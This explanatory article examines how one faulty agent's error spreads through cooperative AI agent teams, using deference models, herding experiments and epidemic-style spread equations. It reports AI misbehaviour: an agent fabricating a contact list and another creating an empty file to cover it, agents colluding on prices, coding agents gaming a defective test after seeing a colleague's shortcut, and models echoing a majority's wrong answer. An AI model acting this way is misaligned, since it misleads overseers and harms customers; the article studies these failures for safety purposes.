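# Cascading failure when cooperative AI agents defer to a single faulty agent

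## What it means for one agent's fault to cascade

A cascading failure among AI agents is a sequence of failures that begins with one agent and spreads because other agents accept its output. Older networks fail in similar ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes power-grid blackouts and flash crashes in financial markets as failures that arise from the connections between parts and that testing each part alone can miss. Among AI agents, the connections are mostly claims and requests. One agent reports a figure, and another builds on it without redoing the work. This saves the group time, but it also lets an error spread from one agent to the next.

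An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and exchanging messages. The agents discussed here run on large language models, which are neural networks that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Surrounding software lets the model plan, act, observe the result and plan again in a loop. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share messages, files or tools while they work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines a link as any channel through which one agent can affect another. Links therefore include direct messages, folders that both agents can open, and message boards like the one that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026.

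Many such systems have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents and gathers their results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) notes that the agents under it generally see only their own piece of the task. This leaves them badly placed to notice that the overall task has gone wrong.

### A team of ten

Suppose a delivery company assigns ten agents, one of them an orchestrator, to plan a new warehouse. One agent looks up how many parcels the region handles. The table gives 40,000 a month, but the agent misreads the heading and reports 40,000 a week, more than four times the true rate. A second agent correctly calculates the floor space needed for that figure. The orchestrator copies both numbers into a shared plan, and the other seven agents use them to start drafting staffing budgets, pricing lorries and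 comparing leases. One of the seven finds a trade article with a much lower parcel count. Because the plan and several other agents have the higher number, it assumes the article is out of date. By evening the orchestrator has sent an offer for a building several times too large.

Apart from the first misreading, few steps in this story look like mistakes. The false parcel count is the seed of the cascade, the first false claim that led to the rest. The orchestrator is a hub, an agent whose output reaches many others. The other agents showed deference, which means they accepted another agent's claim without checking it as they would have checked their own. The team ended in a false consensus, a lasting state in which most of the group relies on the same false claim.

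### What makes an agent faulty

A faulty agent is one whose outputs are wrong or harmful, whether through error, breakdown, bad goals or outside manipulation. Computer engineers use "fault" more narrowly, in a way that explains much about how failures spread. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the incorrect part of a system's state, and a failure as what occurs when the error reaches the output. In the warehouse story, the fault is the first agent's weakness in reading tables, the error is the wrong number in its working notes, and the failure occurs when it reports that number. The report is an external fault for the second agent, where it causes another error and then another failure, and the sequence repeats in each agent that relies on the one before it.

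An agent may stop and send nothing, which Avižienis and colleagues call a silent failure. This delays whoever is waiting and may shift work onto others, but it spreads no false claims.

More often, the faulty agent keeps working and sends wrong output. Language models have uneven abilities, which Reid and colleagues describe as "spiky" capabilities. The same agent may analyse market trends expertly and then misread a bar chart. Its good work elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that the figure it has just passed on is correct, and the message gives the recipient no sign of the error.

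An agent can also mislead deliberately, because an attacker has taken control of it or because it pursues a goal that conflicts with the group's task. Such an agent can choose its recipients and tell them different things. Engineers call a failure Byzantine when users of a system see different wrong outputs, or when some see wrong output and others see correct output. The failure doesn't have to be deliberate, so an accidental malfunction can also qualify. Whether it is deliberate or accidental, the failure may not be apparent to any single recipient.

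Even when faults are rare, a large group of agents is likely to contain at least one faulty agent. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of being faulty during a job, the chance that at least one of *n* agents is faulty is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten agents and 63% for a hundred.

### What makes a sequence of failures a cascade

A cascade is a sequence in which each failure makes further failures more likely, so that one fault spreads. The damage can grow even if the false claim stays the same. In an example that Reid and colleagues constructed, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A procurement agent orders material for 105,000 units at express prices, a planning agent rearranges the factory schedule and books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves a fleet of lorries and warehouse space in three states. The false number also comes to seem better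 supported, because the planning agent has both the forecast and confirmation that material is on its way, even though the material was ordered only because of the forecast.

A real, low-stakes case comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents were organising an event in mid-2025 when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Asked to look the list up, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name instead of pointing out that there was no list. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents each spent more than eight hours searching over four days, while humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. The episode shows that a false claim can spread through a shared folder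 as well as through messages, and among agents that do not all run on the same model, though one anecdote cannot show how common such episodes are.

### Failures that look like cascades

In a common-cause failure, many agents fail alike because they share a model, a prompt or an input, and the failure does not spread from one agent to another. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines a cascading failure as the failure of one element that then causes another element to fail, and a common cause failure as the failure of two or more elements resulting *directly* from a single event or root cause. If the company's own table had been wrong and all ten warehouse agents had read it for themselves, their failure would have been a common-cause failure.

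Counting the agents that are wrong will not settle which of the two has happened. In both cases the failure of agent A makes it more probable that agent B has failed as well:

P(B fails | A fails) > P(B fails)

The difference appears when someone steps in and corrects A's output before B reads it. In a cascade this lowers B's chance of failing:

P(B fails | do(A's output is right)) < P(B fails | do(A's output is wrong))

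Here "do" marks something that an experimenter sets rather than observes. In a pure common-cause failure the two sides are equal, because B never depended on A. The distinction matters in practice because cutting the links between agents can stop a cascade but doesn't help when ten agents share a blind spot.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives an example of agents behaving alike without influencing one another. The company set 30 agents, all running on the same model, to build a computer game together. Eighteen of them gave their branch, a named line of work in the shared code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The agents had all come online at the same moment, so they had little chance to copy one another. Anthropic's explanation is that agents with the same model, surrounding software and context will act very similarly even when they have an enormous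 range of options. An observer who knew only that 60% of the agents had chosen the same name might well have concluded that some had persuaded others.

A shared branch name is harmless, but the same tendency can do damage. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Using a mixture of models does not remove the problem. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

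Real episodes can combine the two. An agent that shares its colleague's blind spots is less likely to catch the colleague's error, so similarity between agents also makes a cascade more likely.

A cascade also differs from collusion, which Hammond and colleagues say generally means secretive cooperation at another party's expense. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same goods at the same wholesale cost, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without one they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Their coordination served their goal of profit at customers' expense. In a cascade, the agents that pass on the fault may gain nothing by it, and the warehouse team would have dropped the parcel count at once had it known the truth.

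The remaining case is an ordinary error that nobody passes on. An agent may miscalculate and then overwrite the result, or it may report the result to a person who notices the mistake. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures because the work never needs the part of the system that contains them.

### The argument in five premises

The concern that one faulty agent could bring down a cooperative group rests on five premises:

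1. Cooperative agents accept much of what their peers tell them or ask of them.
2. Sooner or later some agent in the group will be faulty.
3. The faulty agent's output reaches other agents, directly or through a hub or a shared record.
4. Agents adopt the false claim faster than those already holding it drop it.
5. The group acts on the claim before anyone outside the group intervenes.

If all five premises hold, a single fault can decide what the whole group does, even without malice or incompetence. All five are necessary. Without the fourth, a false claim may reach a few agents and then die out. Without the fifth, the group may still reach a false consensus, but someone stops it before the lease is signed.

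### Who has raised the concern

In their survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues use several terms for the problem. They discuss "error propagation" under "network effects". This includes the corruption of instructions and goals as agents delegate work along a chain, and errors that a malicious agent plants on purpose. They discuss "cascading security failures" separately, under security. Another heading, "correlated and compounding failures", covers both failures that spread between agents and failures that agents share because they are alike.

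The two Australian analyses come from the Gradient Institute, with support from the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In 2025 Reid and colleagues considered only agents controlled by one organisation and listed six ways such systems fail, the first of which is "cascading reliability failures". They also distinguished "monoculture collapse", in which similar agents fail together, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors.

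The 2026 analysis extends to agents from different organisations and rearranges the list. It now treats monoculture and conformity bias as conditions that raise the risk. Both can lead to "false consensus", which Reid and colleagues group with cascading reliability failures under "propagation and contagion". This grouping is sensible for a manager, who faces the same wrong answer either way, but it obscures whether a fault has spread, because only conformity bias involves agents influencing each other.

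| Source | Spread between agents or parts | Likeness without spread |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2018 | cascading failure | common cause failure |
| Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | error propagation; cascading security failures | homogeneity and correlated failures |
| Reid and colleagues, 2025 | cascading reliability failures; conformity bias | monoculture collapse |
| Reid and colleagues, 2026 | cascading reliability failures; false consensus by the "dynamic" pathway | false consensus by the "structural" pathway |

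*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes scenarios in electricity supply and social welfare in which interacting agents harm a large part of society. OWASP, a software-security organisation, includes "cascading failures" in its list of risks for AI agents (Tenable, 2025).

It is less clear how many organisations are exposed today. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of Australian and other industry representatives for their 2026 analysis and found that many organisations had several agents but few had deliberately connected them. The main exception was programming, where commercial coding tools already start groups of worker agents under an orchestrator.

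## Deference: when it is reasonable and how it gives one agent control

The argument's first premise is that cooperative agents accept much of what their peers tell them or ask of them. Agents can do so in different ways and for different reasons, so an experiment on one kind of acceptance may reveal little about the others.

### Four kinds of deference

Three kinds of deference appear in the warehouse team. The second agent adopted a belief when it calculated floor space from a parcel count it had not checked. The agents that priced lorries because the plan called for it were following a request. The agent that found the trade article matched a majority when it dropped its own finding after seeing how many colleagues had the higher number. The fourth kind is flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy. For instance, an agent might praise the orchestrator's plan because the orchestrator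 seems to want agreement.

These kinds of deference overlap. A request can contain a claim, as when the orchestrator asks for lorry prices "for 40,000 parcels a week". The agent may supply the prices without believing that figure, and only a separate question about parcel volumes would show whether it believes it. If seven colleagues each ask an agent to approve a lease and it does, it may be obeying the request or yielding because so many asked. Sending it the same request from only one colleague would help show which.

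When the orchestrator asks an agent to confirm that a plan is sound, it is hard to tell whether the agent agrees out of obedience or flattery. Asking for the plan's worst flaw is a better test, because an obedient agent will look for one and a flattering agent will play it down. If five agents have approved a plan and a sixth does too, the sixth may be following the others or trying to please the plan's author. To find out which, an experimenter can hide the approvals in one trial and the author's name in another. An agent that calls a colleague's forecast excellent may also believe that it is, in which case it should give the same opinion to someone else.

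It is hard to tell from an agent's answer whether it believes the majority or is only matching it. *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm's Wrong One*, by alphasignalai, describes an experiment in which Dahlia Shehata and Ming Li of the University of Waterloo ran three models 22,500 times. Each model had to verify something in three steps, but its prompt included a claim that several named "auditor" models had agreed on a contradictory answer. A model could reach the right answer in its written reasoning and then state the group's wrong one. The next agent in line sees only the stated answer, so the error spreads in the same way whatever the model had worked out. A supervisor who reads the reasoning, however, can still find the right answer there.

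People also blur the line between persuasion and deference. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent to help them analyse data. A coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour at each step, and the specialists chose the favoured option on 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and only 15% mentioned the agent. Their accounts don't show whether they weighed the agent's arguments and were persuaded, or simply deferred to it.

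### How sensible deference goes wrong

Deference can be the best policy for every agent in a group and still lead the whole group to the wrong answer. The economist Abhijit Banerjee showed this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. The process they described is now called an information cascade.

Suppose agents choose, one after another, between two sites for the warehouse, one good and one bad. At the start, each site is equally likely to be the good one. Each agent makes a private survey that points to the good site 70% of the time. The agent also sees which sites the earlier agents chose, but not their survey results. It then picks the site more likely to be good, and tosses a coin if the evidence is balanced.

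The first agent follows its survey. The second makes the same choice if its own survey agrees, but if not, the two surveys cancel out and it tosses a coin. Suppose both choose the northern site and the third agent's survey favours the south. The third agent's survey cancels out the first agent's, leaving only the second agent's choice as evidence. That choice is weaker evidence than a survey because it may have come from a coin toss, but it still favours the north by odds of 17 to 13. The third agent therefore chooses north whatever its own survey shows. The fourth agent can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third agent's choice. It is then in the same position as the third agent and also chooses north, as does every agent after it.

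If the first two agents choose differently, their surveys must have disagreed. The evidence cancels and the third agent starts afresh. The chances for each pair are therefore:

P(both right) = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595

P(both wrong) = 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195

P(they differ) = 0.21

If a pair differs, the process starts over, so the chance that the group ends in a wrong cascade is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%.

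*Steering the Herd* (2025) gives a general condition for the turning point. Everyone who has watched the earlier choices shares a public belief about which option is better. If surveys are right with probability *q*, an agent's choice reveals its survey only while that belief is between 1 − *q* and *q*. Here the limits are 30% and 70%. Two matching choices raise the public belief in the chosen option to 75%, so later choices no longer reveal the agents' surveys and the group stops learning.

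Each agent is reasonable to copy its colleagues, because it would be wrong 30% of the time if it ignored them, and copying lowers that rate. But in a cascade the group loses the evidence in all the later surveys, so the thousandth agent's choice is based on no more evidence than the third agent's. If eleven agents instead voted on their own surveys without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

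A faulty agent that chooses first raises the chance of a wrong cascade from about 25% to about 74%. If the first agent always names the bad site and the others assume it is as reliable as they are, the second agent joins it 65% of the time, which starts a wrong cascade at once. In the other 35% of cases, the two choices cancel and the honest agents start afresh with their usual 25% risk. The total chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.247, or about 74%. The honest agents reason correctly from what they assume, and their only mistake is to assume that the first agent is reliable.

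### One stubborn agent among ten

In an information cascade each agent decides once. Agents that exchange messages over many rounds can change their minds, and the simplest model of this comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each agent replaces its view with a weighted average of the views it hears, usually including its own. In the notation of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, agent *i*'s next view is

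bᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight that *i* puts on agent *j*, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

Take ten honest agents that all hold the value 0, and add a faulty agent that always reports 100. It is a stubborn agent, one that influences others but never changes its own view. Each honest agent puts 5% of its weight on the faulty agent and 95% on the honest ones, itself included. After one round the honest agents stand at 5, and after two at 0.95 × 5 + 5, which is 9.75. After *t* rounds they stand at

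100 × (1 − 0.95ᵗ)

This gives about 51 after 14 rounds and about 90 after 45, approaching a limit of 100. Ten honest agents that began in complete agreement therefore converge on the view of one agent, even though each of them gave that agent very little weight.

Giving the faulty agent a smaller weight only delays this. In each round the honest agents close 5% of the remaining gap to the faulty agent, and nothing widens it again. They cannot return to the original value because their only record of it is one another's current views, which are all moving toward the faulty agent's.

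| Weight on the faulty agent | Rounds to pass 50 | Rounds to pass 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 11 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |

It also doesn't help much if most of the group never hears the faulty agent. If only one of the ten listens to it, again with 5% of its weight, and all ten share the rest of their weight equally among themselves, the group's average still passes 50 after 139 rounds. *Using Gaussian Mixtures to Model Evolving Multi-Modal Beliefs Across Social Media* (2025) gives a general condition for convergence with a stubborn agent. The group converges if the matrix of weights that the other agents place on one another has a spectral radius below 1. The spectral radius governs how fast repeated averaging shrinks or preserves a difference. In the example with ten listeners it is 0.95, and the remaining 0.05 is the weight each listener gives the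 faulty agent in each round.

In the model, the group stays below 100 if it finishes its job early or if each honest agent keeps returning to its own evidence. A group that stops after three rounds has only reached 14.

### How well averaging describes language models

Language-model agents do not follow DeGroot's averaging rule closely. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms over five rounds of discussion. The rule explained only 12% to 30% of the changes from round to round, depending on the model. With Llama-3.1-70B, confidence in the correct disease often rose above every agent's starting level, which cannot happen under any averaging rule. Pokharel and Dantu attribute this to an internal belief that keeps pulling an agent back, whatever its neighbour reports.

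Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested the rule more directly. He measured how eight small models changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing one peer, in 73,080 exchanges, and then simulated groups of 10,000 agents that updated their confidence in the same way. Fixing a tenth of the agents at 95% confidence in one answer moved the group's final average by at most 15 percentage points in 30 rounds. If the agents had averaged as DeGroot supposed, with half their weight on each partner, a group that started at 50% would have moved by about 35 points. The fixed agents mostly prevented agreement. With Llama-3.1-8B, they reduced the share of runs that ended in consensus from 100% to zero.

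So the result that a stubborn agent brings every other agent to its view applies to agents that average their opinions, and language models can resist. But Dhayalkar's test used claims that a model already has opinions about, such as whether goldfish have a three-second memory. An agent has no prior opinion about a warehouse's parcel count, so it probably has less basis for resisting a faulty agent's figure.

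With some of these models, a small steady push adds up even when no agent is faulty. In Dhayalkar's groups of 12 real agents, those running on Gemma-3-4B finished 79% confident in false claims, those on Qwen2.5-7B 73%, and those on Llama-3.1-8B 14%. The results depended heavily on each model's own tendency to drift toward higher or lower confidence and very little on how the agents were connected.

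*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in larger models. Agents that believed nearly everything they heard started with an average opinion of 0.50. Under DeGroot's rule, the average would have stayed there. Groups running on GPT-5.4 ended at 0.50, but groups on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended at 0.15 and groups on Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. The paper attributes these drops to the two models consistently misreading their peers' messages in one direction, which caused errors to accumulate.

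### How readily language-model agents follow one another

Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment is a standard measure of conformity in people. Participants answered easy questions after a whole group had given the same wrong answer, and they conformed on about 32% of these trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts the test to language models by showing each one seven peers who all choose the same wrong option. This kind of test measures how an agent responds to a majority invented by the experimenter, but it cannot show whether agents left to themselves would produce one.

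*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) let the majority form by itself. It recreated the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them, using 13 language models and 168,480 agents. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents had no information about the others. The rest saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and in the strongest version the list also put the most popular songs first.

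All 13 models herded. Hashemi and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, to measure how far the recommendations of agents who saw the counts differed from those of agents who did not. When agents saw only the counts, the divergence was on average about nine times as large as among people, and when the list was also in order of popularity, it was four times as large. In the ordered version, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did, for every model. People's errors tended to fade, with later choices moving closer to the songs' independent appeal in 15 of the 16 human groups, while the language models showed no consistent movement in either direction.

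Some of this herding was reasonable. An agent that may open only four of 48 songs has little information besides titles and counts, and when Hashemi and colleagues let agents open 12, the herding weakened. But agents that could read the full lyrics also judged popular songs more favourably. The comparison with people is less exact because people listened to recordings while the agents read lyrics. Judging songs is also a matter of taste, so the experiment cannot show how often agents would give up a correct answer.

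The number of peers who agree matters as well as the fraction. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to pass on a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had done so. Agents almost never passed it on when 2 of 10 accounts had, but they did much more often when 20 of 100 had. If the same holds for factual claims, an agent in a large team will be more likely to accept a false claim than one in a small team, even when the same fraction of colleagues makes it.

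Agents will also converge when nothing is at stake. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options, with no right answer and no reward for agreeing. In later work, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated discussions with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They found that each agent was influenced both by the majority and by a built-in bias towards certain positions. The majority's influence could outweigh the bias, so that agents with acceptable views when alone settled into a lasting agreement on unacceptable ones.

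A group can settle on an option that its members individually disfavour. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which randomly paired agents each pick a word and earn a reward if they pick the same one. Following others is reasonable in this game because the aim is to match them. But some groups settled on the word that agents of the same model tended to avoid when alone. According to NERDS (2026), the Copenhagen research group that took part in the work, the group size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Tests of one agent in isolation would miss this. *Predictability of Collective Behavior* suggests that single-agent tests can be informative if they show the agent the same social information it would see in the group.

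The experiments closest to ordinary work concern rule-breaking among coding agents. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) summarises 17 of them, which Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran on six models. The agents had to write programs that would pass a defective automatic test. They were told not to get round the test and were allowed to report the problem. In one experiment, 94% of the agents that saw a colleague's shortcut pass the grading system broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work.

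This doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds, because nobody asked the agents to cheat and one colleague is not a majority. Most likely, they adopted a belief about what the grader would accept, since apparent approval affected their behavior. But 59 of 172 agents still broke the rule when a reviewing agent rejected almost every improper solution. In networks of 256 agents, a single planted violation raised rule-breaking from 11% to 30% over successive rounds, though warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread.

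Some agents resisted. In Vaid's experiments, according to Newsroom America, Claude Opus 5.5 was shown a successful shortcut 84 times and recognised every time that the test was at fault. In the song experiment, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, departed much less from independent judgment than the other models did. GPT-5 was close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B was at more than eight times that level. Across the 13 models, those that scored higher on a general index of ability tended to herd less (a rank correlation of −0.85 when the list was in order of popularity). Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks to keep falling as models improve, but warn that harder tasks and social pressure could increase it.

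The premise therefore holds to varying degrees for most of the models tested and fails for some. The agent that resisted best could examine the defect itself. Agents in a working team often cannot do this without excessive effort, which is why they divide the work. Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Weng and colleagues, which found that an agent's readiness to conform is strongly related to its confidence in its first answer. An agent with no first answer, like the one that received the parcel count, has no such confidence to help it resist.

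### When deferring to a better agent pays

Deference usually helps. If one agent is right 90% of the time and another 70%, the weaker agent becomes 20 percentage points more accurate by always adopting the stronger one's answer. A team that banned deference would make more mistakes and duplicate work.

Deferring to a stronger agent makes the weaker agent more accurate, but the group loses a warning. Suppose the stronger agent is wrong in 10% of cases and the weaker one in 30%, and their errors are independent. Without deference, both would be wrong in only 3% of cases. In another 7%, only the stronger agent would be wrong, and their disagreement would give someone a reason to look again. With deference, the agents agree in all 10% of cases where the stronger one is wrong. Keeping the warning would also mean false alarms, because the weaker agent would disagree in the 27% of cases where it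 alone was wrong. Whether the warning is worth those false alarms depends on how much harm an undetected error would do.

Several weaker agents can also provide stronger evidence than one strong agent. If three agents that are each right 70% of the time independently reach the same answer, the odds in its favour are about 13 to 1, which should outweigh a contrary answer from an agent whose record gives odds of 9 to 1. However, different language models often give the same wrong answer, so agreement among three of them provides less evidence than agreement among three independent agents would.

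Experiments on group discussion support both sides. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that groups tended to gain when an agent moved to a majority answer better than its own, and to lose when the majority's answer was worse. In groups of language models, a single such move could turn a gain into a loss or the reverse. Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debate among copies of one model amplified errors, and that on hard problems the group often did worse than a single model working alone. Copies have little reason to defer to one another, since none has a better record than the others. The objection applies only when some agents are more reliable and the others can recognise which ones, and they will misjudge a faulty agent that has a good record.

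The gain from deference also depends on how many agents end up relying on the same source. Liu and colleagues calculate a group's effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted independent opinions that would give an estimate as accurate as the group's. In their model, if nearly all agents attend closely to the same prominent source, this number can stay at eight or below however large the group grows. Spreading attention evenly over everyone an agent can hear raises it to

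(Σ dᵢ)² / Σ dᵢ²

where dᵢ is the number of agents that agent *i* can hear. The result equals the full size of the group only if every agent hears equally many others. For an orchestrator with 99 agents that communicate only through it, the formula gives about 4. In the long run, half of the weight in the group's view falls on the orchestrator.

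## How a false claim spreads from agent to agent

DeGroot's rule treats an agent's view as a number that shifts a little in each round. The false parcel count in the warehouse plan is different, because an agent either builds on it or leaves it out. Models of infectious disease fit this case better. They divide a population into carriers and non-carriers, and the infection spreads if carriers infect others faster than they recover. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a model to teams of language-model agents and compares it with recorded runs. The adapted model expresses the argument's fourth premise, that agents adopt a false claim faster than those holding it drop it, as an inequality.

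### A model of adoption and correction

The model follows a single false claim. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or depends on it. The agent that priced lorries for the warehouse adopted the parcel count even if it never wrote the number down, because its choice of lorries depends on that count. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

Influence depends on who reads whose output. Xie and colleagues draw this as a graph, with an arrow from agent *j* to agent *i* whenever *i* reads what *j* writes. The adjacency matrix A is a grid of numbers that records these arrows, where aᵢⱼ is 1 if there is an arrow from *j* to *i* and 0 if not. Some connections run only one way, as when a reviewer reads a programmer's code but the programmer never sees the review.

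Each agent has a state sᵢ(t), the probability that it holds the claim in round *t*. The average over all agents is the coverage, S(t). The team has reached a false consensus once coverage passes a chosen level and stays above it for a set number of rounds.

Two rates drive the changes. The adoption rate β is the chance per round that an agent takes over the claim from one peer that holds it. The correction rate δ is the chance per round that an agent holding the claim drops it, whether because it checks, reconsiders or simply forgets. The update rule is

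sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) fᵢ(t)

where

fᵢ(t) = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))

The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim but adopted it from at least one colleague. The probability of adoption is 1 minus the product of each colleague's chance of failing to pass the claim on. If β is 0.3 and an agent reads three colleagues who all hold the claim, all three fail to pass it on with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, so the agent adopts it with probability of about 66%. If that agent was already 50% likely to hold the claim and δ is 0.1, its new probability of holding it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.66, or about 0.78.

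Multiplying the chances this way assumes that each colleague persuades the agent independently of the others. In the warehouse, three colleagues may all have copied the count from the same plan, and an agent that knew this would give little weight to the second and third mentions. An agent may also ignore a claim that only a few colleagues repeat but accept it once many do, which is closer to the threshold models used for banks.

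### When a small error grows

While hardly any agent holds the claim, the update rule becomes much simpler. The factor 1 − sᵢ is close to 1, and an agent is very unlikely to hear the claim from two carriers at once, so the separate chances can just be added. With β at 0.3 and three colleagues who each have a 1% chance of holding the claim, the exact formula gives 0.897% and addition gives 0.9%. For the whole team at once, the rule is then

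s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

Here s(t) lists every agent's state, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Over many rounds, the largest growth factor of this matrix comes to dominate. It equals 1 − δ + βρ(A), and it exceeds 1 when

βρ(A) > δ

ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, which also determined whether a stubborn agent would win over a group that averages its opinions. In this model, it measures how fast the number of possible routes for a claim multiplies as the routes get longer.

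In a two-way star, a hub exchanges messages with *n* outer agents that don't communicate with one another. A claim that starts at the hub can reach all *n* agents in one round, and each of them can send it back in the next. The number of routes therefore grows by a factor of *n* every two rounds, or √*n* per round, so ρ(A) is √*n*. In a full mesh of *n* agents, everyone reads everyone else, so a claim can go from each agent to *n* − 1 others and ρ(A) is *n* − 1. In a one-way chain, no route continues past the last agent, so ρ(A) is 0.

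The structure can matter as much as the agents. For a team of ten with a correction rate of 0.3, the model gives these limits:

| Structure | ρ(A) | ρ(A) for ten agents | Adoption rate at which a small error grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star with *n* outer agents | √*n* | 3 | above 0.10 |
| Full mesh of *n* agents | *n* − 1 | 9 | above 0.033 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | none |

### Why the condition fails to predict spread in a chain

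In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is 0, so the condition becomes 0 > δ, which is false whatever the adoption rate. Yet Xie and colleagues report that coverage in their chain reached 92%. Their appendix shows that the chain had no return links that could explain this, since its five agents were connected by four arrows, each running from one agent to the next. In a variant where some neighbours could write back, final coverage was lower, at 82%, even though any return link raises ρ(A) to at least 1.

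The condition concerns long-run growth, which requires a claim to circulate. A claim cannot circulate in a one-way chain, but it can still travel from one end to the other. Suppose the first of five agents starts with the claim, each agent that holds it passes it to the next with probability 0.92 per round (the rate that Xie and colleagues fitted to their chain), and no agent drops it. After four rounds the claim has crossed 3.68 links on average, so 4.68 of the five agents hold it, or 94%.

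If agents sometimes drop the claim and nobody gives it to the first agent again, it eventually disappears from the chain. By then the last agent may already have delivered its work, which in the warehouse example would mean the lease had been signed.

The condition can therefore indicate whether a small error will sustain itself in a team where agents hear back from those they have influenced, but not how far an error will travel down a pipeline or how many agents it will reach before it dies out. For a pipeline that runs only once, the adoption rate β and the pipeline's length matter more. A claim survives *k* links with probability βᵏ, so its chance of surviving four links is 72% if β is 0.92 and 6% if β is 0.5.

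### How much the fitted rates show

Xie and colleagues ran teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times per structure, to estimate the two rates. They planted a meaningless codeword instead of a false claim, and counted an agent as a carrier if its output contained the exact codeword. They then searched for the values of β and δ that best reproduced the rise in coverage.

| Team of five | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Final coverage |
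|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |

The correction rates are the most worrying figures because they suggest that agents almost never drop what they have picked up, but the experiment gave agents little reason to drop it. A codeword is neither true nor false, so an agent that copied it had made no mistake to notice. Xie and colleagues also counted a team as fully infected for all remaining rounds once every agent carried the codeword, so the data could not show any later correction.

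Fitting the model to logs of teams doing real tasks with a planted false claim again gave correction rates (δ) between 0 and 0.02. A separate set of fits gave 0.08 and 0.10 for two systems where the first set had given 0.000 and 0.002, so the data evidently do not determine δ very precisely. This imprecision matters because if δ is zero, any team with a single two-way link meets the condition at any adoption rate above zero, and the condition no longer separates risky teams from safe ones.

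Xie and colleagues intend the adoption rate β to capture how susceptible the agents are and A to capture who hears whom. If the two were cleanly separate, β should be similar in every structure, but it is two and a half times as high in the chain as in the mesh.

The close match between the model and the data is not strong evidence either. The model had two adjustable rates and only four coverage figures to match for each structure. The fit also started all five agents at the first round's average coverage, rather than with one carrier and four non-carriers, so it does not test how a single seed spreads down a chain.

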